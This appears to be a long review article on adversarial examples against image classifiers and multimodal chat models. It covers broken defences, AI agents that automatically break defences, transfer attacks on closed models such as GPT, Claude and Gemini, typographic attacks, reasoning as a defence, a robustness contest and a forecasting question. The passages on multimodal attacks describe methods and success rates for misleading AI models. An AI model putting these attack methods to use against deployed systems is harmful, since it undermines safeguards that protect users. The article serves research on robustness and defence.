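Generating adversarial images on a version of the defence without CrossMax, then submitting them to the full defence, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any other refinement to PGD. CrossMax had been obstructing the attack without making the classifier much more robust. The test covered only 100 images per dataset, but sampling error cannot explain a fall of 50 points.

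A check that existed before the defence would have revealed the weakness. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial image nearby, then runs the designers' own attack on this modified network. If the attack doesn't find an adversarial image, the attack is flawed. The original evaluation code passed this test on only 60% of images.

Fort found a programming error in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation, which had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack still broke the defence, though less completely than the earlier version had reported. The researchers now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program. Defence code can contain errors too. The *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists a 2024 paper in which Carlini broke a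 defence called Sabre by fixing one line of its code.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*TARO*, published in May 2026, proposes a new way to use diffusion models as purifiers and reports that it remains substantially robust against the smooth-change attack that reduced standard purifiers to zero. That attack is a better test than AutoAttack alone, but it was designed for older purifiers. The researchers averaged over 20 random runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed about 100 to get the most from their attack on a different randomised defence. With 64 images, an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Until somebody outside the team designs an attack for this purifier, its robustness is the same kind of claim as DiffPure's was in 2022.

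Wang's 2026 classifier, whose design obstructs gradients, is in a similar position.

Other researchers no longer aim to resist every attack from the start. In continual robust training, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, the defender retrains the model as new attacks become known and tries to preserve its resistance to the old ones. According to Talluri's review, the method preserves that resistance across more than 100 combinations of attacks but offers no guarantee against attacks outside its training. It could suit a company that can update its classifier every week, but it does not help with a contest or a forecast about one finished classifier, because attackers can devise new attacks after the final update.

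### The record of broken defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 of the defences they examined, which came from leading conferences. Masked gradients were already a well-known problem by then. Most designers knew they had to try adaptive attacks, and the designers of these 13 defences had done so. No single method would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that a tester has to fit each attack to its target by hand.

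*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, including nine in a 2022 study by Francesco Croce and others. The table lists the main re-evaluations. No single delay applies where one study covers defences of different ages.

| Defences and year of re-evaluation | Tested | Outcome | Time from publication to break |
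|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors of attacked images, 2017 | 10 | All 10 failed | Varies |
| Defences from ICLR 2018 | 9 | 7 broken | 3 months between the two conferences; the attacks were online earlier |
| Defences with adaptive tests of their own, 2020 | 13 | All 13 broken | Varies |
| Models in the first AutoAttack study, 2020 | More than 50 | Robust accuracy below the claim for all but one | Varies |
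| Defences that adapt to each input, 2022 | At least 9 | 9 broken | Varies |
| *Ensemble everything everywhere*, 2024 | 1 | Broken | 3 months, with a corrected attack later |
| Diffusion purification, 2024 | One family of methods | Broken | About two and a half years |

For purification, the delay runs from 2022, when DiffPure appeared, to 25 November 2024, when Kassis and colleagues posted the first version of their paper. By then, stronger attacks had already reduced DiffPure's measured robustness.

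The table somewhat overstates the failure rate, because researchers prefer to attack defences that look breakable and rarely write a paper about a failed attack. This bias affects the AutoAttack study less, because it ran the same procedure on a large number of models. In many cases, it measured accuracy more than ten points lower than earlier evaluations had. Those evaluations had seriously overstated the models' robustness, but the models often still had some.

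The delays do not show how long a defence can resist an attack. Zhang and colleagues observe that by 2020, breaking a defence no longer required new research ideas, only the patient use of known techniques. A defence may stay unbroken for two years because it is strong, because its gradient takes a lot of computation, or because nobody has tried to break it.

### AI agents as attackers

Breaking a single defence is rarely enough for a publication, which is one reason many defences are never independently tested. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents, meaning language models that can read files and run code, could do this testing unaided.

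To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it relied on outdated software. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 simplified defences from a course on breaking them.

The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a standard ℓ∞ budget, and has to return altered images within that budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half of its accuracy on clean images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that works through four steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model by the AI company Anthropic, the numbers fell at each one:

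| Step | Successes among the 51 real defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from an image to confidences | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

Most of the agent's difficulties were with software. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of the programming library, because the models kept calling functions that it does not contain. When the agent obtained a masked gradient, it never found a way to correct the masking.

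In the newest published scores, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Coding agents have improved since, so current ones could probably break more. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

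A score of 100% may be impossible, because no attack can push a truly robust defence below half of its clean accuracy. The results also do not establish whether any individual defence is robust, since the team may have run some of them with poor settings. The benchmark covers only small pixel changes, so it does not measure how well an agent could search for unrestricted adversarial images.

Even so, a run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first set of tests. At this price, designers can have every new defence attacked before they publish it. How much they learn from a failed attack depends on how good the attacker is. Suppose that 5% of new defences are truly robust, that no attack breaks those, and that an agent breaks a share r of the rest. The probability that a surviving defence is robust is then

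0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − r))

With r = 0.37, survival raises the probability only from 5% to about 8%. With r = 0.95 the probability rises to about 51%, and with r = 0.99 to about 84%. The 5% is only an illustration, but whenever the starting probability is low, it stays low after survival unless the automated attacker catches nearly every weak defence.

Cheap automated attackers also make unexamined defences less valuable. Until now, an obscure system with messy code had some protection because breaking it took an expert several days. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which was reasonable for fixed programs. But an agent can read the code and adjust its attack, and this already works in a substantial minority of cases.

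### What has survived

Defenders also have a good case, because evaluation is far better than it was in 2018. AutoAttack gives every model the same minimum test, the retrained-layer check can expose a weak attack, and several groups have published code for attacking diffusion purifiers properly. Because these techniques are public, careful designers can use them to break their own defences before others do.

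Adversarial training has also held up under years of attack. The two ICLR 2018 defences that did not rely on masked gradients both trained on attacked images, and Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training the notable exception among defences without proofs. Its best CIFAR-10 result has risen to about 75%. Earlier researchers had tried the idea and wrongly dismissed it, so the failure of one version of a defence does not prove that the idea behind it is worthless.

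Certificates have also held, with two qualifications. First, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", by Amin Ghiasi and others, as a way to break certified defences. The attack makes smooth changes that are larger than the certificate covers, and the classifier then certifies its wrong answer for the new picture. The theorem remains true, but the certificate would mislead a user who takes it to mean that the label is correct. Second, according to Talluri, a recent benchmark found bugs in three established programs that produce such proofs, so a certificate can be wrong because of an error in the code that issued it.

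Some researchers are nonetheless pessimistic. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe even robustness to small pixel changes as largely unsolved after a decade of work, and note that the great majority of research has stayed with that narrow problem. Adversarial training and certificates both require specifying in advance which changes the attacker may make. Perceptual training covers more changes than pixel budgets allow, but still only those that alter an original photograph in ways people would overlook.

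## Multimodal models as image classifiers

Most defences described so far protect networks that choose from a fixed list of labels. Much image recognition now uses multimodal models, which process images and text together and are trained on far more images. Some researchers hope that scale and longer reasoning will make these models robust without a special defence.

### How a multimodal model classifies

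CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn their input into a list of numbers called a vector. As Salvatore and colleagues explain, the image encoder f and the text encoder g produce vectors that a program can compare by the angle between them:

similarity(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

To classify a picture, the user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a bicycle". The program returns the class whose description is most similar to the picture. The user can change the classes by writing new descriptions, without retraining the model.

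CLIP's similarity scores are close together. Even random static scores about 0.25 against a simple description, while a matching photograph scores about 0.3. CLIP multiplies the scores by about 100 in the released models before the softmax step. If a photograph of a bird scores 0.30 for "bird" and 0.25 for "bicycle", the confidence in "bird" is about 99.3%. An attacker who swaps the two scores gets "bicycle" with the same confidence.

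Chat models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about a picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. A vision encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into vectors, and a language model takes these as input along with the question. A user can ask "Is this a bird or a bicycle?" and allow "not sure" as an answer. Whether the model abstains then depends on how the question is worded, and its answer usually doesn't include a confidence score between 0 and 1.

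The language model receives only the encoder's vectors. If an altered photograph of a bird produces vectors like those of a bicycle, the language model has little information with which to correct the mistake.

### Written words that override the object

Captions on the web often repeat words in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so CLIP learned to read text in images. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple "iPod" with 99.7% confidence. This typographic attack requires a pen and paper but no gradients. People can still recognise the apple, so the photograph is an unrestricted adversarial input. Under the bird-or-bicycle rule, the note would have to go beside the bird, like a patch. The rule would probably allow it there, because a written word is not a depiction of a bicycle.

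A user can tell a chat model to ignore any writing in an image. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested this instruction on a photograph of baseball players with an insulting sentence printed on it. A white-box attacker also changed the pixels by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the sentence. The instruction did not protect LLaVA-v1.5, an open chat model with an ordinary CLIP encoder. It made the attack much harder on Delta2-LLaVA, an adversarially trained version, but only when the researchers supplied a correct description as the start of the answer. Because the attack combined the printed words with computed pixel changes, the test does not show how far the words alone mislead these models.

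Images that get a chat model to break its rules are a different problem from misclassification, because the model may recognise the picture correctly and still give a forbidden answer.

### Computed images that transfer to closed models

To attack a closed chat model by transfer, an attacker can use open encoders as surrogates. The attacker chooses a source photograph x, say of a bird, and a target photograph, say of a bicycle. The program then looks for the change δ that minimises

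Σ D( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over several open encoders fₘ, and D is small when two pictures have similar vectors. The attack transfers if the closed model's encoder represents pictures in a similar way to the open encoders.

Jia and colleagues used three versions of CLIP and two other open models, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. Their program matches groups of image patches as well as the vectors for whole pictures. It also averages the gradient over copies of the picture with altered brightness and colour, so the change depends less on one encoder's quirks.

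The team attacked 1,000 pictures, each with its own target picture. Each closed model described the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words each, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares the new attack with the best earlier attack on each model.

| Closed model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
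| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

In August 2026, the team tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The new attack succeeded against them 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 75.0% for six older commercial models. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that the newer models are more robust, because the team had chosen the attack's settings using the older six.

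Newer models resist older attacks better. A 2025 paper on an attack called M-Attack claimed in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-Attack succeeded on only 23.4% of pictures with GPT-5.4 and 49.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's own attack raised these rates to 44.5% and 76.8%, and a few months later Jia and colleagues reached 67.2% on GPT-5.4.

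Smaller tests also give mixed results on whether newer models are more robust. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that lightweight GPT-5 models withstood transferred attacks better than their GPT-4.1 counterparts. Those attacks altered both pictures and captions, and the models had to say whether the two matched. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher attack success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

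Transfer depends heavily on attacking several encoders together. When Yuan and colleagues used a single CLIP encoder instead of three, their attack succeeded only 6% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 23% on Claude.

Cleaning the picture with simple methods helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tested six methods on the older commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures. The attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression and to 58.7% with DISCO, the most effective of the six. An attack adapted to these defenses would probably succeed more often.

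These success rates don't measure confident mistakes, because the models described pictures freely instead of choosing between labels and had no explicit option to abstain. A rating of 0.5 means GPT-4o judged the main subject to be the same, which is a fairly lenient standard. The perturbation budget is also four times the usual one for ImageNet. People in Veerabadran and colleagues' study made few errors on single pictures with changes of this size, so most of the altered photographs probably keep their labels. However, a change designed to resemble the target for five encoders at once may leave traces that people notice, and only a panel of judges could determine how many pictures remain unambiguous.

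On the other hand, an unrestricted attacker could use far larger changes, written words or a picture from a diffusion model.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Many chat models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether more reasoning makes models harder to attack. The researchers did not train the models on attacked inputs, and in most of the text tasks they gave no hint that an attack was coming. On arithmetic problems, for instance, an attacker inserted text to make the model answer "42". For any fixed strength of attack, the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer.

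For images, the researchers used o1-v, a version of OpenAI's o1 model that accepts pictures, and listed the possible labels in the prompt. One test set was ImageNet-A, the collection of natural photographs that earlier networks got wrong. Another was Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with changes of up to 16/255, which other researchers had computed to fool Google's Bard chatbot. The third contained the unaltered originals of the Attack-Bard pictures. These are approximate figures from the study's charts:

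| Images | Accuracy with little reasoning | Accuracy with the most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 72% | 80% |
| Attack-Bard, unaltered | 88% | 93% |
| Attack-Bard, altered | 54% | 61% |

More reasoning improved accuracy on all three sets, but the gap between altered and unaltered pictures stayed above 30 points. The altered pictures were not designed for o1-v, so an attack tailored to it would probably lower its accuracy further. The image tests used special prompts to focus the model on robustness, and McDonald and colleagues note that these prompts were not published.

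Longer reasoning also failed to help in some text tasks. When a program repeatedly reworded requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues say this is because it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules. That doesn't explain the Attack-Bard result, where each photograph has a recorded label and the attack still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. The researchers also found a prompt that made o1-mini, a smaller model, reason less and become easier to attack.

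*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also become more robust with longer reasoning. But when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

McDonald and colleagues reused the Attack-Bard pictures to test their suspicion that reasoning helps only if the encoder still passes on usable information. They compared three versions of LLaVA on questions with 30 possible labels, asking the models either to answer directly or to describe the picture first.

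| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered, direct | Unaltered, with reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Encoder only, 2/255 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Encoder and chat training, 8/255 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning significantly improved accuracy on altered pictures only for the adversarially trained models, but this depends on their strict threshold for significance. The ordinary model gained 6.5 points, which would pass a more common threshold, and with 200 pictures it is hard to distinguish that from a gain of 9.5. The accuracies themselves are more convincing, because the ordinary model with reasoning was still much less accurate than FARE-LLaVA without it.

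Larger language models also misclassified most of the altered pictures. When the models chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, reasoning raised Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's accuracy from 27.0% to 27.5% and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's from 13.0% to 18.0%.

To test seeing and reasoning separately, one experiment had the three LLaVA models describe the altered pictures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose a label from each description without seeing the picture. For a photograph of a coot, a black water bird, ordinary LLaVA described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" both with and without extended reasoning. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, and Claude chose the wrong bird without extended reasoning but "American coot" with it. Across the whole set, extended reasoning did not improve Claude's answers when the descriptions came from ordinary LLaVA.

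Tests on closed models fit this account. Yuan and colleagues ran their attack on three models with and without extended reasoning. The success rate changed from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees before reasoning begins.

### White-box tests and secret weights

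McDonald and colleagues could also run white-box attacks, because LLaVA's weights are public. They report earlier results for questions about photographs, under attacks with a budget of 4/255. Ordinary LLaVA answered 0% of the questions correctly, FARE-LLaVA 23%, and Delta2-LLaVA 61%.

In one set of tests, ordinary LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object in one of four pictures, while a PGD attack tried to force a particular wrong answer. With a budget of 16/255, the attack needed about six steps on average to succeed on ordinary LLaVA. It failed on Delta2-LLaVA within the limit of 100 steps, although a longer or better attack might succeed. With a budget of 64/255, it succeeded on Delta2-LLaVA too, but in one case it did so by making a football visibly cube-like. If judges would no longer call the object round, the answer "cube" is not a confident mistake.

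Outsiders cannot run such tests on GPT, Claude or Gemini, because computing exact gradients requires the weights, which the developers keep secret. Black-box attacks may miss pictures that an attacker with the weights could find, so the transfer rates are lower limits on that attacker's success rate.

Tests of closed models are also hard to repeat. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update these models without notice and may add filters before or after them. A second team may therefore be testing a different system under the same name.

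None of these studies ran an unrestricted white-box test such as bird-or-bicycle on a closed frontier model. The developer could run one, or give an outside evaluator access to the weights. Anyone with enough computing power could run one on a large open model, but the result would not establish how the closed models behave.

### Will scale and reasoning solve the problem?

Natural photographs give the most reason for optimism. Accuracy of up to 80% on ImageNet-A is high for pictures chosen because earlier networks failed on them. An attacker limited to unaltered photographs may find very few confident mistakes by a current model on the easier task of telling birds from bicycles, though this would need to be tested.

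Scale can also help against computed changes if the training includes them. Zaremba and colleagues cite AdvXL, a 2024 project that adversarially trained a network with about a billion weights on about five billion examples. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71% robust accuracy at 4/255, about nine points above the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Ordinary training at scale has not had the same effect. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP matches an enormous range of meaningless images to a caption, despite its huge training set. Attacks computed on a few open encoders still change the newest closed models' descriptions in more than half of cases, and success rates have not fallen steadily from one version to the next. The same attack succeeded more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Opus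 4.8.

On current evidence, the vision encoder is still the main weakness for computed images. Reasoning can help a model use the encoder's output better, but it cannot reliably restore details that an attack has removed. McDonald and colleagues propose adversarially training the encoder and then letting the model reason. They showed that this helps InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, but suggest that others still need to try it on frontier models.

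## The contest and the forecasting question that tried to define success

In 2018, researchers proposed a public contest that would run an unrestricted white-box test on any classifier whose designers agreed to publish it. Six months later, users of a forecasting website began predicting when image recognition would become robust against unrestricted attackers. The contest had a prize and the forecast has a closing date, so each should have produced a definite answer.

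### The contest rules

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced the contest on 13 September 2018. The organisers all worked at Google except Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI. They published the detailed rules as a draft and asked readers to look for ways to win a prize without solving the problem.

A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive its weights and the code for training and running it, and they may submit any image. A single confident mistake breaks the defence if the human judges confirm it.

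Brown and colleagues chose this task because people agree on the answers and ordinary machine learning already gets perfect scores on ordinary test images. They also wanted a task that nobody could solve with a hand-written program. If the task had been to reverse a string of letters, they would have had to require entrants to use machine learning, and they expected the best entries to cluster at the edge of whatever definition of machine learning they chose.

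To enter the contest, a defence had to meet four conditions:

- It makes no mistakes on 80% of a private set of clean images, the eligibility set, and may abstain on the rest.
- It withstands every adversarial image that attackers have submitted so far.
- It labels at least one image per minute on a P100, a graphics processor common at the time.
- Its code is readable and uses a standard programming library.

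The paper's main text states the first condition more loosely, as 80% accuracy. A classifier that mislabelled one clean image in five would satisfy that wording but not the detailed rules.

The speed limit is generous, although computing a full certificate by randomized smoothing would probably have taken too long. Smoothing with fewer noisy copies would have been fast enough.

A defender could try to cheat by memorising the eligibility set. A program that recognised only those images and abstained on everything else would be useless but almost impossible to break. The images were private, but someone could learn about them by submitting many slightly different defences and seeing which ones passed. Brown and colleagues therefore reserved the right to run further tests on new images. They cited a 2015 case in which organisers barred a team at the Chinese company Baidu from an AI competition.

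### Staking, appeals and the review board

At first, attackers who broke an accepted defence earned recognition but no money. The defence became a candidate for the main prize once somebody staked it by offering a small prize to the first team to break it.

The organisers planned to appoint a review board from researchers who had helped with the contest. Every few weeks, the board would stake the defences it thought had some chance of winning, preferring peer-reviewed work. A team could also stake its own defence by putting up the attackers' prize itself, and would get the money back if nobody broke the defence.

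Half of the prize pool would go to the first defence that stayed unbroken for 90 days after staking. If several defences from the same batch survived, they would share that half. The other half would pay for the attackers' prizes. Brown and colleagues had not yet decided how large the pool would be.

Paying for a stake discourages teams that expect to lose, but only slightly. Let D be the main prize, s the stake and p the team's estimate of its chance of surviving. On average the team gains

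p · D − (1 − p) · s

which is positive whenever p is greater than s/(D + s). With an invented main prize of $50,000 and a stake of $1,000, a team would profit on average if it had more than a 2% chance of surviving. The reward for attackers would also be small in this example, so a defence that took an expert several weeks to break might survive because nobody thought the work worthwhile.

The contest would run in weekly rounds. Each Friday night the organisers would collect the week's attacks, publish them and send them to the human judges. A team could submit up to ten images a day, or 900 over the 90 days. This limit protects the judges' time and barely hinders attackers, because they have the defence's weights and can try millions of images on their own computers before submitting one that works. The limit matters more against a defence that randomises its answers, since an image that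 fooled it in an attacker's own tests might fail on the official run.

Defenders who thought an image ambiguous could appeal to the review board, which would ask more judges or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, because they could usually submit a similar image instead. Board members could not win prizes and had to stand aside when they had a conflict of interest, such as having recently co-written a paper with a contestant. Before awarding the main prize, the board would re-examine every image the judges had rejected, and the organisers would rerun all the attacks.

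These rules avoid several weaknesses of ordinary tests. The defence is public and complete before the attacks begin, outsiders have a reason to attack it, and the attackers can adapt to it. The 90-day limit is harder to justify. Diffusion purification appeared in 2022, and attackers did not break it until late 2024. Attackers in the contest might have been quicker, since they would have had a prize and far more freedom. But surviving for three months is only modest evidence that a classifier never makes a confident mistake.

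### The warm-up

Before offering any money, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. These are programs that use the same method on every defence, however it works. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the contest's public code repository, lists three:

- SPSA, which makes small ℓ∞ changes, on 1,000 images.
- A grid search over rotations and shifts, on 1,000 images.
- The boundary attack, which makes small ℓ₂ changes, on 100 images.

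SPSA and the boundary attack need only the classifier's outputs. SPSA estimates the gradient from pairs of slightly different images. It picks a random list v of plus and minus ones, adds a small multiple c of it to the image x, subtracts the same multiple from another copy, and compares the losses:

g ≈ (L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)) / (2c) · v

Averaging over many random lists gives a usable direction. The boundary attack starts from an image that the classifier mislabels and moves it towards the original photograph while keeping the label wrong.

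The main leaderboard has four entries. Each figure is the classifier's accuracy at 80% coverage. The common corruptions column shows accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur.

| Entry | Date | Clean | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch ResNet, undefended | 1 October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Keras ResNet, undefended | 29 September 2018 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
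| TRADESv2 | 17 January 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | 14 December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The organisers supplied the two undefended networks as baselines. The Keras network had been trained on ImageNet, which probably explains why it handled rotations so much better. Both failed almost completely against small pixel changes, even though birds and bicycles look nothing alike.

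Baseline scores could also vary a lot between runs. In a September 2018 copy of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a PyTorch ResNet entry scored 12.8% under SPSA. The entry dated less than three weeks later scored 2.5%.

The contest also included a simpler test with two classes of MNIST digits. The organisers' adversarially trained network labelled 19.6% of the digits correctly under SPSA and none under the other two attacks. Nobody else's entry appears on that leaderboard.

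The January 2019 entry, by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network for answering differently on an attacked image than on the original. According to Ecosyste.ms' *TRADES*, a copy of the designers' code page, the method had won the robust-model track of a 2018 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The leaderboard marks the entry as not open source, so it could not have competed in the full contest in that form. In the full contest, 99.5% would also count as failure.

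The December 2019 entry came from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato. Uesato knew one of the attacks well, having been the first author of the 2018 paper on SPSA that the organisers cite. The entry's name refers to a method from Qin, Martens and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. During training, the program measures how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight line near each image x:

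γ(x) = max over δ in the budget of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |

It then adds a penalty for large values of γ. If the loss is nearly linear, the gradient at x predicts the effect of every small change to x, so a few attack steps during training reveal most of what a stronger attack could do. The penalty also counters masked gradients by discouraging sudden bends in the loss that would mislead an attacker.

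This was a serious defence, and its designers published the code, but its perfect score applies only to these tests. A classifier that fails on 3% of images from the boundary attack would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. The method targets changes within a norm budget, and none of the warm-up attacks involves drawing a new bird, changing a bicycle's colours or searching a generator for failures.

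### A trivial defence that beats two of the attacks

Brown and colleagues showed how little a good warm-up score might mean by writing a defence of their own. It takes an existing network and does two things:

1. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every value of the image.
2. It returns a confidence of exactly 1 for the label with the highest score and 0 for the other.

The noise defeats the boundary attack by shifting the boundary slightly between queries, so the attacker cannot follow it. The second step defeats SPSA. Suppose the network's confidence in "bird" is 0.93 for one copy of the image and 0.91 for the other. SPSA would normally use this difference to find its direction, but the defence returns 1 for both copies, so the estimated gradient is zero.

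Brown and colleagues report that this completely stopped both attacks. It does not help against rotations and shifts, because the grid search tries every combination and needs no gradient. But the undefended Keras network already scored 92.2% against those. With the organisers' two steps added, it would probably have looked close to solving the whole warm-up, although the network itself would have been as fragile as before.

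An attacker in the full contest would have beaten this trick easily. The code is public, so they could have deleted the second step, read the original scores and averaged the gradient over several noisy copies. The organisers included the trick to explain why the real contest needed attackers who could respond to each defence. They also expected some designers to accidentally fit their defences to the three attacks.

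Judging by its published method, Qin and Uesato's entry did not work this way. No one could have distinguished the two kinds of defence using only the leaderboard.

### Whether the contest ever opened

Brown and Olsson had promised to launch the full contest once defenders could conclusively beat the fixed attacks. In a status note from April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were preparing to launch it, that Qin and Uesato claimed to have solved the warm-up, and that an advisory board was checking the claim. The note appears in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the repository on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

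The launch apparently never happened. The code in Brown and colleagues' repository was last changed on 17 September 2020, and a listing with data from December 2025 still gives that date. In July 2024 the repository still had the April 2020 note and an invitation to submit defences to the warm-up. There is no sign of a prize amount, a staked defence, a judged attack or a winner.

The organisers do not explain the delay in their status note. The repository moved from Google to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Catherine Olsson, one of the organisers, worked on grants for adversarial robustness. She was the investigator for a $330,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Zico Kolter's research at Carnegie Mellon University. The move suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody meant to continue the project.

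The full contest never took place, so nobody has tested a defence under its rules, including the best warm-up entry, which scored 100% in every column. The lack of a winner therefore doesn't show that robust classifiers are impossible, nor does that entry's unbroken record show that it is robust.

### The Metaculus question

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts of future events into a community prediction. Its question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* opened on 11 March 2019 and closes on 29 December 2030. For a question about a date, each user spreads probability over the possible dates. The community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%.

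Public copies of the question from 2024 and 2025 show its title, dates and forecasts, but not the conditions under which Metaculus will resolve it. Those conditions matter because the title does not specify who must show that a classifier is robust, on which images, or for how long. If the conditions refer to the contest's main prize, the forecast has depended since 2020 on whether anyone revives the contest, but if they refer to robustness in general, a result from elsewhere could resolve the question.

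| Date of copy | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance of a date after the question closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 77 | 29 July 2024 | 25 August 2026 | 7 July 2029 | 16.7% |
| 31 August 2025 | 78 | 18 August 2024 | 21 September 2026 | 27 July 2029 | 16.8% |
| 15 October 2025 | 79 | 10 August 2024 | 2 September 2026 | 15 September 2029 | not shown |

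The first row comes from an earlier copy of the question on Metaculus. The last row comes from a list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021). That list leaves out the chance of a later date.

### Updating the forecast when nothing happens

All three median dates have now passed. In August 2026, attacks that outsiders had computed on open models still changed how the newest multimodal models described images, which suggests that the problem had not been solved. A forecaster can calculate what the old curve implies if the event had not happened by the curve's median date.

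In the copy from August 2025, half of the probability lies before 21 September 2026. If that date arrives and nothing has happened, the first half is gone, and the forecaster has to rescale the rest so that it adds up to 100% again. Each remaining share is therefore divided by 0.5:

| Period | Share in the original forecast | Share if nothing had happened by 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 September 2026 | 50% | 0% |
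| 21 September 2026 to 27 July 2029 | 25% | 50% |
| 27 July 2029 to the end of 2030 | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| After 2030 | 16.8% | 33.6% |

The median moves nearly three years later, to 27 July 2029, and the chance of a date after 2030 doubles to about 34%, even with no change in opinion about image recognition.

The calculation does keep the old curve's assumptions about the pace of progress. These become visible when the curve is turned into a yearly rate, meaning the chance that the event happens within a year if it has not happened before:

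| Period | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|
| March 2019 to August 2024 | 5% |
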